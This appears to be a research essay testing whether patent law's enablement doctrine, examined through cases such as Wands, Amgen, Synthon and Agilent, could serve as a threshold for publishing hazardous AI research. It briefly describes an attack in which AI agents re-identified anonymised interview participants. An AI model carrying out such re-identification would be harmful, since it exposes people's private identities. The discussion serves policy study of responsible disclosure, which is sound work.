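# Patent law's enablement test as a threshold for publishing hazardous AI research

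## The question and the argument to be tested

A researcher who obtains an AI result that someone could misuse has to decide how much of it to publish. The researcher can publish nothing, announce only the result, describe the method, print pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), release working code, or release the model weights (the numbers set during training that make the model work). Each further step gives honest readers more to check and build on, but also leaves malicious readers less to work out.

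To get a patent, an inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it without undue experimentation, meaning more trial and error than is reasonable to expect of such a reader. US lawyers call this requirement enablement, and European lawyers call it sufficiency of disclosure. Patent offices and courts therefore have long experience of judging whether a reader could carry out an invention from a written account. The question is whether the same judgement could mark the point at which a published AI result gives hazardous help.

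*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. A researcher used AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, to re-identify people who had taken part in interviews for the AI company Anthropic. The researcher published enough of the method to show that the attack was feasible and its reach, but withheld the tools, the code, the detailed prompts and anything else that would make it easy to repeat, and reported the problem to Anthropic. The researcher judged the added risk of publishing to be limited, because such agents are widely available and the attack needs neither special infrastructure nor advanced skill. But if the attack takes so little skill, a reader who learns that it works, and roughly how, may be able to supply the missing steps with the same public tools, in which case withholding them protects less than it seems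 to. Patent courts decide a similar question, for a different purpose, when they judge whether a description enables its reader to carry out an invention.

### The patent bargain

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until twenty years after filing. After that, anyone may do so, and the published patent shows them how. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this as an exchange of temporary exclusivity for public disclosure. An inventor who prefers not to disclose an invention can keep it as a trade secret instead, which protects against theft but not against a competitor's independent discovery.

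A patent's specification describes the invention and how to make and use it. Its claims define what the owner may stop others from doing, and *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* describes their purpose as warning the public what the patent does and does not cover. Enablement requires the specification to teach enough to match the full scope of the claims. A patent fails this test if it claims every light bulb but explains how to make only one type. It also fails if it claims a bulb with a tungsten filament but does not explain how to make the filament, and nobody else has published a way.

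That last condition involves the prior art, which is everything available to the public before the patent's relevant date. No one can validly patent what the prior art contains. But an inventor may also rely on what people in the field already know. If the textbooks of the day had explained how to make tungsten filaments, the inventor could have left that step out.

Courts judge enablement from the standpoint of a hypothetical reader, the skilled person, who has ordinary skill and common knowledge in the field but no inventive ability. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) states the US rule that the disclosure must teach the skilled person to make and use the invention across the whole scope of the claims without undue experimentation. US courts weigh eight considerations, called the Wands factors, to decide how much experimentation is undue. The article also applies the rule to inventions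 that AI systems produce by routes no human can follow. A specification that reports a successful outcome but omits the steps or parameters a skilled person would need to repeat it may well fail the enablement test.

Applying the enablement test to publication instead of patents would reverse the incentive of the person who knows the method best, even though the judgement about the reader might be identical. A patent applicant loses by teaching too little and so has good reason to argue that the text is complete, whereas a researcher under a publication rule would lose by teaching too much and so would argue that the reader still has a great deal to work out.

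### Hazard, uplift and the things a text does not contain

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information which may cause harm or "enable some agents to cause harm". Bostrom's definition uses the verb "enable", as patent law does, but sets no threshold, so a vague hint and a complete set of instructions can both be information hazards.

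A narrower notion is uplift, which is how much a publication or tool increases a person's chance of causing a given harm. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used similar language. One of its examples of a dangerous AI capability was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) takes its account of such capabilities from the order. Unlike Bostrom's definition, the order's wording specifies a type of person and a change in what that person can do. Anyone who wants to apply enablement to misuse must similarly specify the likely misuser, meaning the person or group whose use of a publication people fear, and state their skills, money and time.

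With AI, what such a person can do depends heavily on things other than the text, including compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model. A reader with a perfect description of how to train a very large model cannot carry it out without a way to pay for the compute. Having the model's weights lets a person skip the training, which largely answers the question raised in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) of how files that are just arrays of numbers can be dangerous to release. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adds that people can run openly released weights on their own machines or on rented ones, where misuse is harder to monitor. The enablement test is hard to apply to weights because it concerns what a disclosure teaches, and weights teach their holder almost nothing about how to build the model.

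### Openness and the skill a reader needs

AI researchers connected openness with the reader's skill independently of patent law. An early landmark, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It proposed that researchers in areas of special concern should assess a capability's risks before publishing it, and use that assessment to decide whether and how fully to publish. Its model was computer security, where people who find a flaw often publish a proof of concept but withhold the fully working attack.

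A diagram in an appendix to the report shows the idea in three steps, from a vague description of an achievement, to pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. Each step is more open than the last and leaves another person needing less skill to reproduce the capability. In the accompanying text, Brundage and colleagues added that the less a researcher shares, the more skill and compute an outsider needs to reach the same capability. They acknowledged that sharing less lowers the risk of misuse but also slows research and hinders legitimate uses. Their example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful both to fraudsters and to people who test an organisation's defences with its permission.

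Brundage and colleagues also noticed that real publications fall between the steps. Groups at the time often released a learning algorithm's code without the hyperparameters, the settings a developer has to get right before training works. Others described everything except one crucial component for preparing the data. Brundage and colleagues allowed that openness might have several dimensions. They ended the discussion with a list of open questions, including whether anybody could say anything "fine-grained yet generalizable" about how much skill and compute a reader needs to recreate a capability from code, pseudocode or other shared material.

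So the diagram ranks the options without measuring how much each one helps a stranger. A researcher can see from it that pseudocode helps less than code does, but not whether pseudocode already helps too much.

Hagendorff refined the order a year later. His scale of availability has eight grades: a mere idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. He also listed other factors that affect how easily a reader can reproduce the work, including the cost of the hardware and software and whether the code has comments. Like the 2018 report, he concluded that people need more expertise when a paper gives fewer details, and that abuse becomes less likely because expertise is scarce. But he thought the wider trend was toward deskilling, with ready-made tools and manuals reducing the knowledge people needed. The deanonymization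 attack of 2026, which its discoverer says people can run without writing code, fits that prediction rather well.

A single scale also hides differences between readers. Hagendorff ranks source code above trained models, although someone who can program but cannot afford to train a model would gain more from a trained one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued more generally that insight, code and weights each help different people most. Anyone setting a threshold on the scale therefore has to specify whose abilities they are assuming, as patent law does with the skilled person.

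Researchers ranked their obligations to share in a similar order. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people with papers at leading machine-learning conferences in the autumn of 2019. The response rate was 17% of the 3,030 people contacted, and each respondent rated only three of seven aspects of research. Among those who rated each aspect, 84% thought that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, and 22% thought the same of the trained model. Of the whole sample, 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of adverse impact. These results seem to support a rule that restricts weights but not descriptions. The enablement test, however, would restrict a high-level description if it were enough to enable the likely misuser, even though most respondents who rated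 such descriptions considered sharing them compulsory.

Researchers were less open in practice than the norm suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that researchers often did not publish the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. They divided the release decision into what to release, when, and to whom. Enablement bears directly only on what to release. It does not help researchers decide whether to wait until defenders are ready, or whether to use managed access, which means giving withheld material only to vetted people under conditions.

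Whittlestone and Ovadya also quoted Google's policy at the time, under which reviewers considered the scale of benefit against downside, the nature and uniqueness of the work, and the options for mitigation. These considerations are sensible, but they set no threshold for publication. Patent law is attractive because its enablement test has to produce a yes-or-no answer.

### The argument in five premises

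The case for borrowing the test runs as follows. The last premise is also the practical conclusion.

1. A publication aids misuse only if a reader can reproduce the hazardous result with its help.
2. Patent law has a workable way to decide whether a reader could.
3. Reviewers can re-aim that test from the skilled person to the likely misuser.
4. The test deals correctly with what a paper leaves out: model weights, compute and tacit know-how, the skill that people gain by practice or personal contact and that a written method does not carry.
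5. So researchers may publish results that fall short of enabling, and should restrict those that enable.

The first four premises, if true, support only half of the fifth. Premise 1 makes reproduction necessary for aiding misuse, so if no likely misuser can reproduce a result from a paper, at least that objection to publishing it disappears. But the premises don't make reproduction a sufficient reason to restrict a paper. The misuser might already have been able to do the same thing from older sources, or the paper might also enable a far larger number of people who are building defences. The restrictive half of premise 5 needs two further premises, that the paper adds meaningfully to what misusers could already do and that the harm this threatens outweighs the drawbacks of restriction that Brundage and colleagues described.

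The words "with its help" are also ambiguous. On a generous reading, even a bare idea helps. Hagendorff, following Bostrom, warns that merely learning of a harmful use for machine learning may prompt somebody to put it into practice. Premise 1 is then close to a truism, but the patent test does not fit this reading, because a bare idea usually enables nobody in the patent sense. On a strict reading, the text must enable the reader to succeed, given common knowledge and a reasonable amount of trial and error. This reading matches the patent test but makes premise 1 much easier to doubt, because a paper could save a capable misuser months of work and still fall short. The argument needs a single reading on which premise 1 is true and the patent test applies.

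### Whether anyone has proposed it

Five web searches and one search of a preprint archive found no outright proposal to use enablement as a threshold for publishing hazardous AI research. None of them covered a law-review or news database, so a proposal may well exist in a legal journal.

The nearest match is a biology proposal by Gorman (2011), who argued in *Patent Office as Biosecurity Gatekeeper* that the US government should require amateur biologists to undergo biosafety training, personnel screening and laboratory registration a year before they could apply for a patent. The proposal uses the prospect of a patent to influence applicants' conduct and does not depend on how much the specification teaches. *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (2024) considers whether patent offices should refuse patents on surveillance technology that could enable human-rights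 violations. It mostly rejects the idea, partly because disclosure opens such systems to public scrutiny, so it treats what a patent teaches as a benefit.

Legal scholars have also examined how AI affects the patent tests themselves. Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, argues that AI drug discovery unsettles the concept of the skilled person, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* raises doubts about enablement for opaque inventions. Both papers address who should get a patent.

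Proposals to restrict AI research mostly sort it by subject. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyse a scheme under which US agencies would classify sensitive AI research, following the precedent of the law that classifies nuclear research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit some lines of research because they could advance AI capabilities even without more training compute. Under an enablement test, two papers on the same dangerous capability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on how much each one left for the reader to do.

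## How patent law decides whether a disclosure enables

In two situations, patent law tests whether a reader could carry out an invention. The specification in a patent application must enable what the inventor claims. An earlier publication cited against a patent must also have enabled the invention, because a text that taught the public nothing usable is a poor reason to refuse a later inventor a patent. US courts demand less of the earlier publication than of the specification. Anyone applying the enablement test to hazardous research therefore has to choose between two standards, and some papers would meet only the lower one.

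### What the statutes require

In the United States, section 112(a) of title 35 of the US Code requires a patent specification to describe the invention and explain how to make and use it, in "such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a person skilled in the field to do so. It separately requires the inventor to set out the best way they know of carrying out the invention.

Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose the invention in a manner "sufficiently clear and complete for it to ..." by a person skilled in the art. The UK Patents Act 1977 uses nearly the same words.

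Both texts require that a skilled reader be able to carry out the invention, but neither specifies how much work that may take. Courts developed the limit of "undue experimentation," a phrase that appears in neither text, so its meaning has to come from the cases.

### Counting successes in Wands

The leading US case is *In re Wands* (1988), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. Jack Wands and two co-inventors had applied in 1980 for a patent on tests for hepatitis B that used antibodies, proteins the immune system makes to stick to a particular target. The claims required antibodies of the IgM class that bound very tightly to a protein on the surface of the virus. To get a steady supply of a single antibody, researchers immunised mice, fused the mice's antibody-making cells with tumour cells, and grew the hybrids as separate cell lines, each making one antibody.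 They then had to screen the lines, because many of them made useless antibodies.

The patent office conceded that readers could get the starting materials and that the methods were either well known or adequately described, but it objected that the results were too unreliable. The inventors' first four attempts at fusing cells had produced nothing. The next six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly to the virus protein. The inventors analysed nine of these and froze the other 134. Four of the nine met the terms of the claims, three made the wrong class of antibody, and the inventors never measured how tightly the remaining two bound.

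Nobody disputed these figures, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions from them. The patent office divided four by 143 and got a success rate of 2.8%, while Wands divided four by nine and got 44%. The office counted every frozen line as a failure, but it is unlikely that they all were. If only four of the 143 lines had qualified and the inventors had picked nine at random, the chance of their picking all four would have been about 1 in 130,000. Wands made a similar statistical argument. The office objected that nobody had shown the nine to be a random sample, which was reasonable because the inventors had chosen them from only two of the fusions.

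The court sided with Wands. It pointed out that, under the office's reasoning, an inventor who made and stored more cell lines without testing them would make the method look less predictable. It thought an "experiment" in this field meant the whole attempt to obtain a suitable antibody, from immunising the mice to the final screening. The inventors had gone through that procedure three times and succeeded every time. The same laboratory records therefore gave a success rate of 2.8%, 44% or 100%, depending on what counted as an attempt. The court added in a footnote that even a 2.8% rate would not have obliged it to find the experimentation undue, because no numerical cutoff can settle the question.

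To reach its conclusion the court weighed the eight Wands factors, which it took from an earlier patent-office decision:

1. how much experimentation the reader would need to do
2. how much guidance the text gives
3. whether the text contains working examples
4. what kind of invention it is
5. what the prior art already offers
6. how skilled people in the field usually are
7. how predictable the field is
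8. how broad the claims are

Only the guidance and the working examples are features of the text. The amount of experimentation depends on both the text and the reader, and most of the other factors describe the field. Two equally detailed papers can therefore differ in whether they enable if standard methods usually work in one paper's field but not in the other's.

The factors also allow a good deal of trial and error. The court quoted an earlier case: "The key word is 'undue,' not 'experimentation'". It also quoted a passage that permits considerable experimentation if the work is routine, or if the specification gives reasonable guidance about which direction to take. A text can therefore be enabling even if the reader must carry out a long and expensive search, but even a short search may be too much if it requires the reader to have an inventive idea.

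Judge Pauline Newman dissented on the main point. She thought that four proven examples out of 143 did not support a claim to all such antibodies, and that Wands needed enough data or theory to show that the results were reasonably predictable across the whole class. Her disagreement with the majority was more about how much Wands could claim than about whether a reader could get one suitable antibody.

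### The full scope of the claim

The Supreme Court considered the problem of breadth in *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al* (2023). Amgen had developed antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to a protein called PCSK9 and blocking it. Its patents gave the exact make-up of 26 of them but claimed every antibody that attached to the protein in the right place and blocked it. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), that class potentially contained millions of antibodies.

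Amgen argued that readers could find the rest by following two methods in its specification. One, which it called a roadmap, was to make a wide range of candidate antibodies and screen them for the ones that worked. The other, "conservative substitution", was to start from an antibody known to work, swap some of its building blocks for similar ones, and test the result. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough, calling the methods "little more than two research assignments" in a passage that BioWorld reported. The roadmap described the trial and error by which Amgen had found its own antibodies, and readers would have to repeat that process without knowing in advance which candidates would work.

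The Court applied the rule that a specification must enable "the full scope of the invention as defined by its claims", as quoted in Manatt's *Supreme Court Holds Invalid Cholesterol Drug Patent*. It still allowed for a reasonable amount of experimentation. As the Congressional Research Service's *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) points out, Amgen could and did patent the specific antibodies it had discovered. Nobody doubted that the specification enabled those 26 antibodies.

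Wands and Amgen seem to differ in what the inventors claimed. The amount of work involved does not easily distinguish them, since both sets of inventors expected readers to generate candidates and screen them. Wands had evidence that a standard procedure would reliably produce members of the class, whereas Amgen claimed every antibody that performed a particular function, including antibodies quite unlike any it had made. The patent office did not regard the two decisions as inconsistent, and in January 2024 it told its examiners to keep using the Wands factors.

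### An earlier publication can enable with less

A patent claim fails for anticipation when a single earlier disclosure already made the invention available to the public. That disclosure must be enabling, but in the United States it can contain considerably less than a valid specification must.

A text that tells chemists how to make a compound but not what it is useful for can prevent a later patent on the compound, even if it discloses too little to earn one. This happened to the chemist Klaus Hafner. As Quimbee's *In re Hafner* recounts, he filed German patent applications for some new compounds in 1959, and at least one German patent issued in 1961. The US patent office rejected his 1960 American application because it did not disclose any use for the compounds. Hafner filed again in 1964 and explained the use, but the office rejected that application because his own German patent and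 an article by someone else had already disclosed the compounds. The U.S. Court of Customs and Patent Appeals upheld the second rejection in *Application of Klaus Hafner* (1969).

The Federal Circuit applied both standards in *Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham* (2005), a dispute over using the drug finasteride to treat prostate cancer. Rasmusson could not claim the dates of certain earlier applications because they had not given a skilled reader enough reason to believe that the treatment would work. But the court also held that an earlier European application describing the treatment was enabling for the purposes of anticipation, which does not require "proof of efficacy".

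A recent attempt to change the law centred on that phrase. Agilent, a maker of laboratory equipment, owned two patents on chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that direct the gene-editing system CRISPR to its target. The modifications kept the molecules from breaking down. Synthego, a competitor, argued that an abandoned patent application by Pioneer Hi-Bred had anticipated the claims. The examples in that application were "prophetic", meaning they described work nobody had yet done. According to Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Enablement Standards* (2025), Agilent complained that the application covered "over a quadrillion quadrillion possible combinations" and gave no guidance on which would work.

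The patent office's tribunal nevertheless found the application enabling, largely because of the state of the field. According to Synthego's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), chemists had used these modifications for decades to stabilise RNA in other systems, and they could make a guide RNA in about a day with commercial equipment. Only seven of the roughly 250 guides that Agilent tested had failed. The tribunal took this low failure rate as evidence that a reader of the earlier application would have succeeded too, which helped to defeat Agilent's patents.

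The Federal Circuit affirmed the decision in June 2025. Agilent had relied on the Supreme Court's ruling against Amgen, but the judges held that an earlier publication needs to enable only one embodiment, meaning one concrete version of the invention, and not the full scope of a claim. On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Rejects Cert Bid For CRISPR Patent Validity Ruling*, 2026). That left the decision standing, but it does not mean that the justices agree with it.

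### The presumption that a publication enables

US law also presumes that a printed publication enables what it describes. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Agilent Technologies argued that the presumption unlawfully makes patent owners prove their patents are valid. Agilent added that even evidence that the described thing does not work may fail to rebut the presumption, because an earlier publication needs no proof of efficacy.

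Synthego replied that the presumption only determines which side must argue the point first. Once a challenger produces a publication that describes the invention, the patent owner must offer a "non-frivolous argument" that the publication does not enable it. The challenger must then prove that it does. Synthego gave two practical reasons. The patent owner is usually better placed to identify the gaps, and because parties often don't dispute enablement, requiring proof for every document would make patent cases far more expensive.

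Both reasons apply fairly well to the review of hazardous research. The researcher knows better than any reviewer what a draft leaves out and how long the missing steps took to work out. Reviewers could presume that a draft enables and ask the researcher to explain why it doesn't. They would have to treat the explanation with some caution, though, because the researcher has an interest in publishing.

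### A recipe that failed and still enabled

British courts have separated two easily confused questions: whether an earlier document disclosed an invention, and whether it enabled a skilled reader to make it. In the House of Lords case *Synthon BV v. Smithkline Beecham plc* (2005), two drug companies had independently found that a particular salt of the antidepressant paroxetine was better suited to medicines than the form then on sale. Synthon filed first, with an application that described the salt in crystalline form and gave a method for making the crystals. SmithKline Beecham then patented the crystals, and Synthon tried to have that patent revoked, arguing that its own application had anticipated it.

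Synthon engaged Sir Jack Baldwin, an Oxford professor and leading organic chemist, and his colleague Robert Adlington to repeat the method in its application. At first they got no crystals. They eventually produced some, but only by skilled manipulation that the application did not describe. At trial Synthon changed its argument, saying that the method had failed because the solvent was unsuitable, that crystallisation normally takes some trial and error, and that an ordinary chemist would have tried another solvent. SmithKline Beecham's own expert agreed in cross-examination that such changes were straightforward. The trial judge found that a skilled reader would have obtained crystals within a reasonable time, and revoked SmithKline Beecham's patent. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, but the House of Lords restored the revocation.

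Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading opinion, thought the Court of Appeal had confused disclosure with enablement. On his account, disclosure requires the earlier text to describe something that would necessarily fall within the later claim if anyone made it. It isn't enough that a reader might get there by adapting the text. Enablement requires that a skilled reader could get the described thing to work, and the law assumes this reader is willing to experiment. Synthon's application plainly described the crystals, so the disclosure was complete. The failure of its printed method mattered only for enablement, and skilled chemists could overcome it with what they already knew.

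He also saw no reason why the test of enablement should differ between earlier publications and specifications, which puts British law at odds with American law. But courts in both countries agree that an earlier publication need only deliver one thing within the claim. Lord Hoffmann accepted that Synthon's application could anticipate even though it covered a "myriad" of compounds, because one of them was the compound that SmithKline Beecham had claimed. The courts differ over whether an earlier publication can count as enabling when it doesn't meet the standard for a specification in other respects, such as showing that the thing is useful.

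For AI research, the case is a reason not to rely on failed replications. Suppose a reviewer asks a colleague to run the method in a draft, and it does not work because the draft omits some settings or misprints one. Under Lord Hoffmann's approach, the reviewer would still have to ask whether a competent reader would find the right settings by ordinary trial and error. The code without hyperparameters that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 might well be enabling under this approach, if searching for hyperparameters is routine work for its readers.

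### Which standard suits misuse

A publication rule should start from the anticipation standard. WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2025) explains in its note on the Agilent case that the full-scope requirement exists to stop patent owners from getting a broader monopoly than their specification justifies. Publishing a paper gives the author no monopoly, so that reason for the requirement does not apply.

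The test would also produce some alarming results if applied to misuse. Amgen's specification failed under section 112(a), yet a reader who wanted one working antibody could have copied any of the 26. If a paper described 26 working ways of doing serious harm and claimed to enable millions more, a rule modelled on section 112(a) could clear it for publication because readers would have trouble finding the millions, even though a misuser would need only one of the 26.

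Suppose each new cell line in Wands had a 2.8% chance of meeting the claims, which was the patent office's pessimistic estimate. A reader would then need to screen about 36 lines on average to find one that did, and would have a 94% chance of finding at least one among the first hundred. The examiner, who was considering a claim to the whole class, thought that rate was poor, but it would be quite good for someone who needs only one success and can test candidates cheaply.

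Broadening a claim also has opposite effects under the two standards. It makes the claim harder to enable under section 112(a), because the specification has more to cover, but easier for an earlier publication to defeat under the anticipation standard, because the publication needs to disclose only one of the things the claim covers. A publication has no claims, so reviewers would have to define the hazardous capability themselves. If they define it very broadly, the anticipation standard will catch many papers, including some that enable only a harmless version of it.

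The voice-imitation software that Brundage and colleagues discussed shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a paper enables its readers to imitate one speaker who has recorded hundreds of hours of audio in a studio. If reviewers define the hazard as "imitating a person's voice", the paper enables it. But the paper is much less useful to a fraudster who has only a short recording of the bank customer they want to impersonate. Reviewers therefore need to include the misuser's purpose in their description of the hazard, so that a paper meets the test only if the single version it enables would serve that purpose.

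A more serious problem with adopting the anticipation standard unchanged is that usefulness counts for little under it. Hafner's German patent anticipated without disclosing a use, and Pioneer Hi-Bred's examples anticipated though nobody had tested them. A misuser, by contrast, needs something that works and needs to know what to do with it. Agilent Technologies posed a hypothetical in which somebody uses an AI tool to list every chemical compound that researchers have ever contemplated and manufacturers could make, labels them all as cures for cancer, and publishes the list. Agilent feared that such a list could defeat a later patent on a real cure. Synthego called the concern speculative and said that the case had nothing to do with AI. Whatever the answer in patent law, a comparable list of possible attacks, nearly all of them useless, would give a misuser very little help. A court can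 pick out the relevant entry because it has the later patent in front of it, but a misuser would have to search the list without any such guide.

A publication rule should test whether the text enables the likely misuser to make and use at least one working version of the hazardous capability. This combines the one-embodiment rule from anticipation with section 112(a)'s requirement that readers learn how to use what they make.

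The rule should drop two other parts of the anticipation standard. Lord Hoffmann's condition that the earlier text must *necessarily* lead to something within the claim protects later inventors from attacks made with hindsight. A paper whose method produced a hazardous result in half of all attempts would fail that condition but still be extremely useful to a misuser, who could try again. Anticipation also requires a single document to disclose the whole invention, but a misuser can combine several. With these changes, the rule borrows somewhat less from anticipation than it first appeared to, but it keeps the principle that one working version is enough, which is where the two US standards differ most.

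### How predictable the answers are

Premise 2 also requires the test to be workable, and disagreement in the leading cases casts doubt on that. In *Wands*, the patent office refused the claims and the Federal Circuit allowed them over a dissent. In *Rasmusson*, the office's tribunal held that the European application did not enable, and the Federal Circuit held that it did. In Synthon's case, the first court found enablement, the second did not, and the third did. In Amgen's case, the jury found the specification adequate, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. Agilent's is the only one of the main cases here in which every decision-maker reached the same answer.

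These cases make the test look less predictable than it is. Parties appeal when the outcome is in doubt, so the leading cases tend to be the hard ones. The remark in Synthego that parties often don't dispute the enablement of an earlier publication suggests that many documents are clear enough for both sides to agree on. The same would probably be true of AI papers. Few people would need the eight factors to decide that a working program with instructions is enabling, or that a press release with no technical content is not. The test is least predictable for papers between these extremes, where researchers would most want help.

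In those cases the doctrine leaves much to judgement. The Wands factors have no assigned weights, and the court refused to set a numerical cutoff. Neither side in Wands offered evidence of how many cell lines people in the field would have considered unreasonable to screen. The judges had to decide for themselves what counted as one experiment, and the result depended largely on that choice. In Synthon's case the trial judge found that a chemist would succeed within a "reasonable time", and the House of Lords did not say how long that was.

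Courts differ on whether enablement is a question of law or of fact. In Wands, the Federal Circuit treated it as a question of law and decided it afresh, deferring only on the underlying facts. Lord Hoffmann treated it as a question of fact and thought appeal courts should be slow to disturb an experienced trial judge's answer. A publication system would also need to decide how far a second panel of reviewers should defer to the first. More decisions will change if the second panel can reconsider them from the beginning, but if it must defer, much will depend on who sat on the first panel.

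Courts also have help that reviewers of AI papers would mostly lack. The judges in Synthon's case had laboratory experiments, expert witnesses for both sides and the cross-examination that drew out the decisive concession. The cases also took years. Synthon began its case in March 2001 and won it in October 2005. The Federal Circuit ruled on the Wands application eight years after it was filed. Synthego challenged Agilent's patents in 2022, and the dispute over their validity ended in 2026. A researcher deciding whether to post a paper may have only a few weeks and nobody to argue the other side.

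Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weak form. Patent law gives reviewers a good set of questions and requires them to decide yes or no, which is more than Google's 2019 list of considerations did. But it does not give them a measurement that two careful reviewers could expect to agree on. This matters less in patent law, because many mistakes there can be corrected. If an examiner wrongly accepts a specification as enabling, a competitor can later have the patent revoked, as Sanofi did with Amgen's. A reviewer who wrongly decides that a hazardous paper is not enabling has no comparable remedy once people have copied it. Reviewers who borrow the test would therefore have good reason to treat close cases as enabling, at least when the possible harm is grave, although patent law has no such rule.

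## The skilled person and the likely misuser

Patent law tests every text in a given field against one imaginary reader, the skilled person. Premise 3 is that reviewers can put the likely misuser in this reader's place. The substitution is not simple, because patent lawyers have given the skilled person some abilities that no real reader has and left out others that a misuser might well have. AI agents make it harder still by increasing what almost any reader can do.

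### An average practitioner who has read everything

Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) use the office's *Person skilled in the art*, which defines the skilled person as a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who knows the field's common general knowledge at the relevant date. The skilled person also has access to everything in the prior art and the means to do the field's routine work and experiments. They look for ideas in neighbouring fields, and even in remote ones if prompted.

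According to the EPO's *Definition of the skilled person*, which summarises decisions of the office's appeal boards, no accepted definition credits the skilled person with inventiveness. American law allows them slightly more. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about obviousness, the Supreme Court said the skilled person has "ordinary creativity" and is not an automaton.

The skilled person has access to all the prior art but is not assumed to know all of it. Common general knowledge is the part that practitioners know or would find in a standard textbook, and it is what an author can most safely leave out. The EPO's *Common general knowledge of the skilled person* explains that a single publication does not normally belong to common general knowledge. European practice makes an exception for fields too new for textbooks to cover, including much of AI research. A technique in AI can go from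 one preprint to everyday use within months, so a step that an author omits because it is hard may soon be common knowledge.

Under *Wands*, the routine trials expected of the skilled person need not end in a polished product. *The Enablement Requirement*, part of the US patent office's manual for examiners, does not require a "perfected, commercially viable embodiment" unless the claim specifies one.

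When an invention draws on several fields, the skilled person can be a team. The specification then need only enable specialists in each field to carry out their own part, according to the USPTO's *Specification Must Be Enabling to Persons Skilled in the Art*.

The EPO's appeal boards have stressed that the skilled person is not a real person and cannot be equated with the inventor, the opponent, the examiner or the judges. The boards accept some odd results, such as a skilled person who knows about any technology once used in public, even if most practitioners would never have heard of it. British courts keep the skilled person somewhat closer to real life. According to the legal blog post *the skilled addressee*, their rule is that the make-up and mindset of the skilled team must be "founded in reality", and its members have a practical interest in making the invention work.

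### How courts fix the level of skill

US courts can consider six things when they decide how skilled the skilled person is:

- the inventor's education
- the education of people working in the field
- the problems they typically meet
- how earlier workers solved those problems
- how quickly innovations arrive
- how sophisticated the technology is

In *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, Meara (2002) complained that the Federal Circuit had given very little guidance on how to use these factors.

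All six describe a legitimate profession. A court can ask antibody chemists what an ordinary antibody chemist can do, as the judges in Synthon's case heard from chemists about crystals. Reviewers have much poorer evidence of what an ordinary fraudster can do, because misusers do not publish their qualifications and the ones who are discovered may be the less competent ones.

The skilled person's field can matter more than their level of skill. In one EPO appeal, an opponent attacked a patent on a motor-vehicle invention by starting from a document about tumble dryers. The board thought the attack failed whichever reader it assumed, because a vehicle engineer would never have consulted that document and a specialist in domestic appliances would not have found the solution obvious. Reviewers face a similar choice, since a paper on imitating voices may give a machine-learning engineer enough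 to carry out the method but not a telephone fraudster. They should decide which of the two they are worried about before they read the draft, because otherwise they can pick the reader who gives the answer they want.

### The misusers in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies have already written short profiles of likely misusers. Their safety frameworks set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and most of the levels for chemical and biological weapons specify whom the model would help. Current examples are OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

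| Threshold | Actor | What the model would help the actor do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 | novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | create known biological or chemical threats | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, tier 3 | "an expert", or no human at all | develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model complete the production of a biological one | not stated |
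| Anthropic, known weapons | people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | not stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | "a well-resourced team" | do what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists | a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | no generative AI |

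Anthropic's footnotes are the most specific. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The "small number" of specialists it would otherwise have to recruit from might be in the hundreds. Anthropic says it has in mind the kinds of teams that actual threats would plausibly involve.

States get less attention as beneficiaries. Google mentions that well-resourced state actors might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks. Anthropic brings states in at its highest level, for models that can automate research, where it recommends that developers argue that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

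These profiles are a better starting point for reviewers than the skilled person because they cover education and money. OpenAI's novice has some relevant technical training and Anthropic's may have a science degree, so neither fits the common picture of a novice as a random member of the public.

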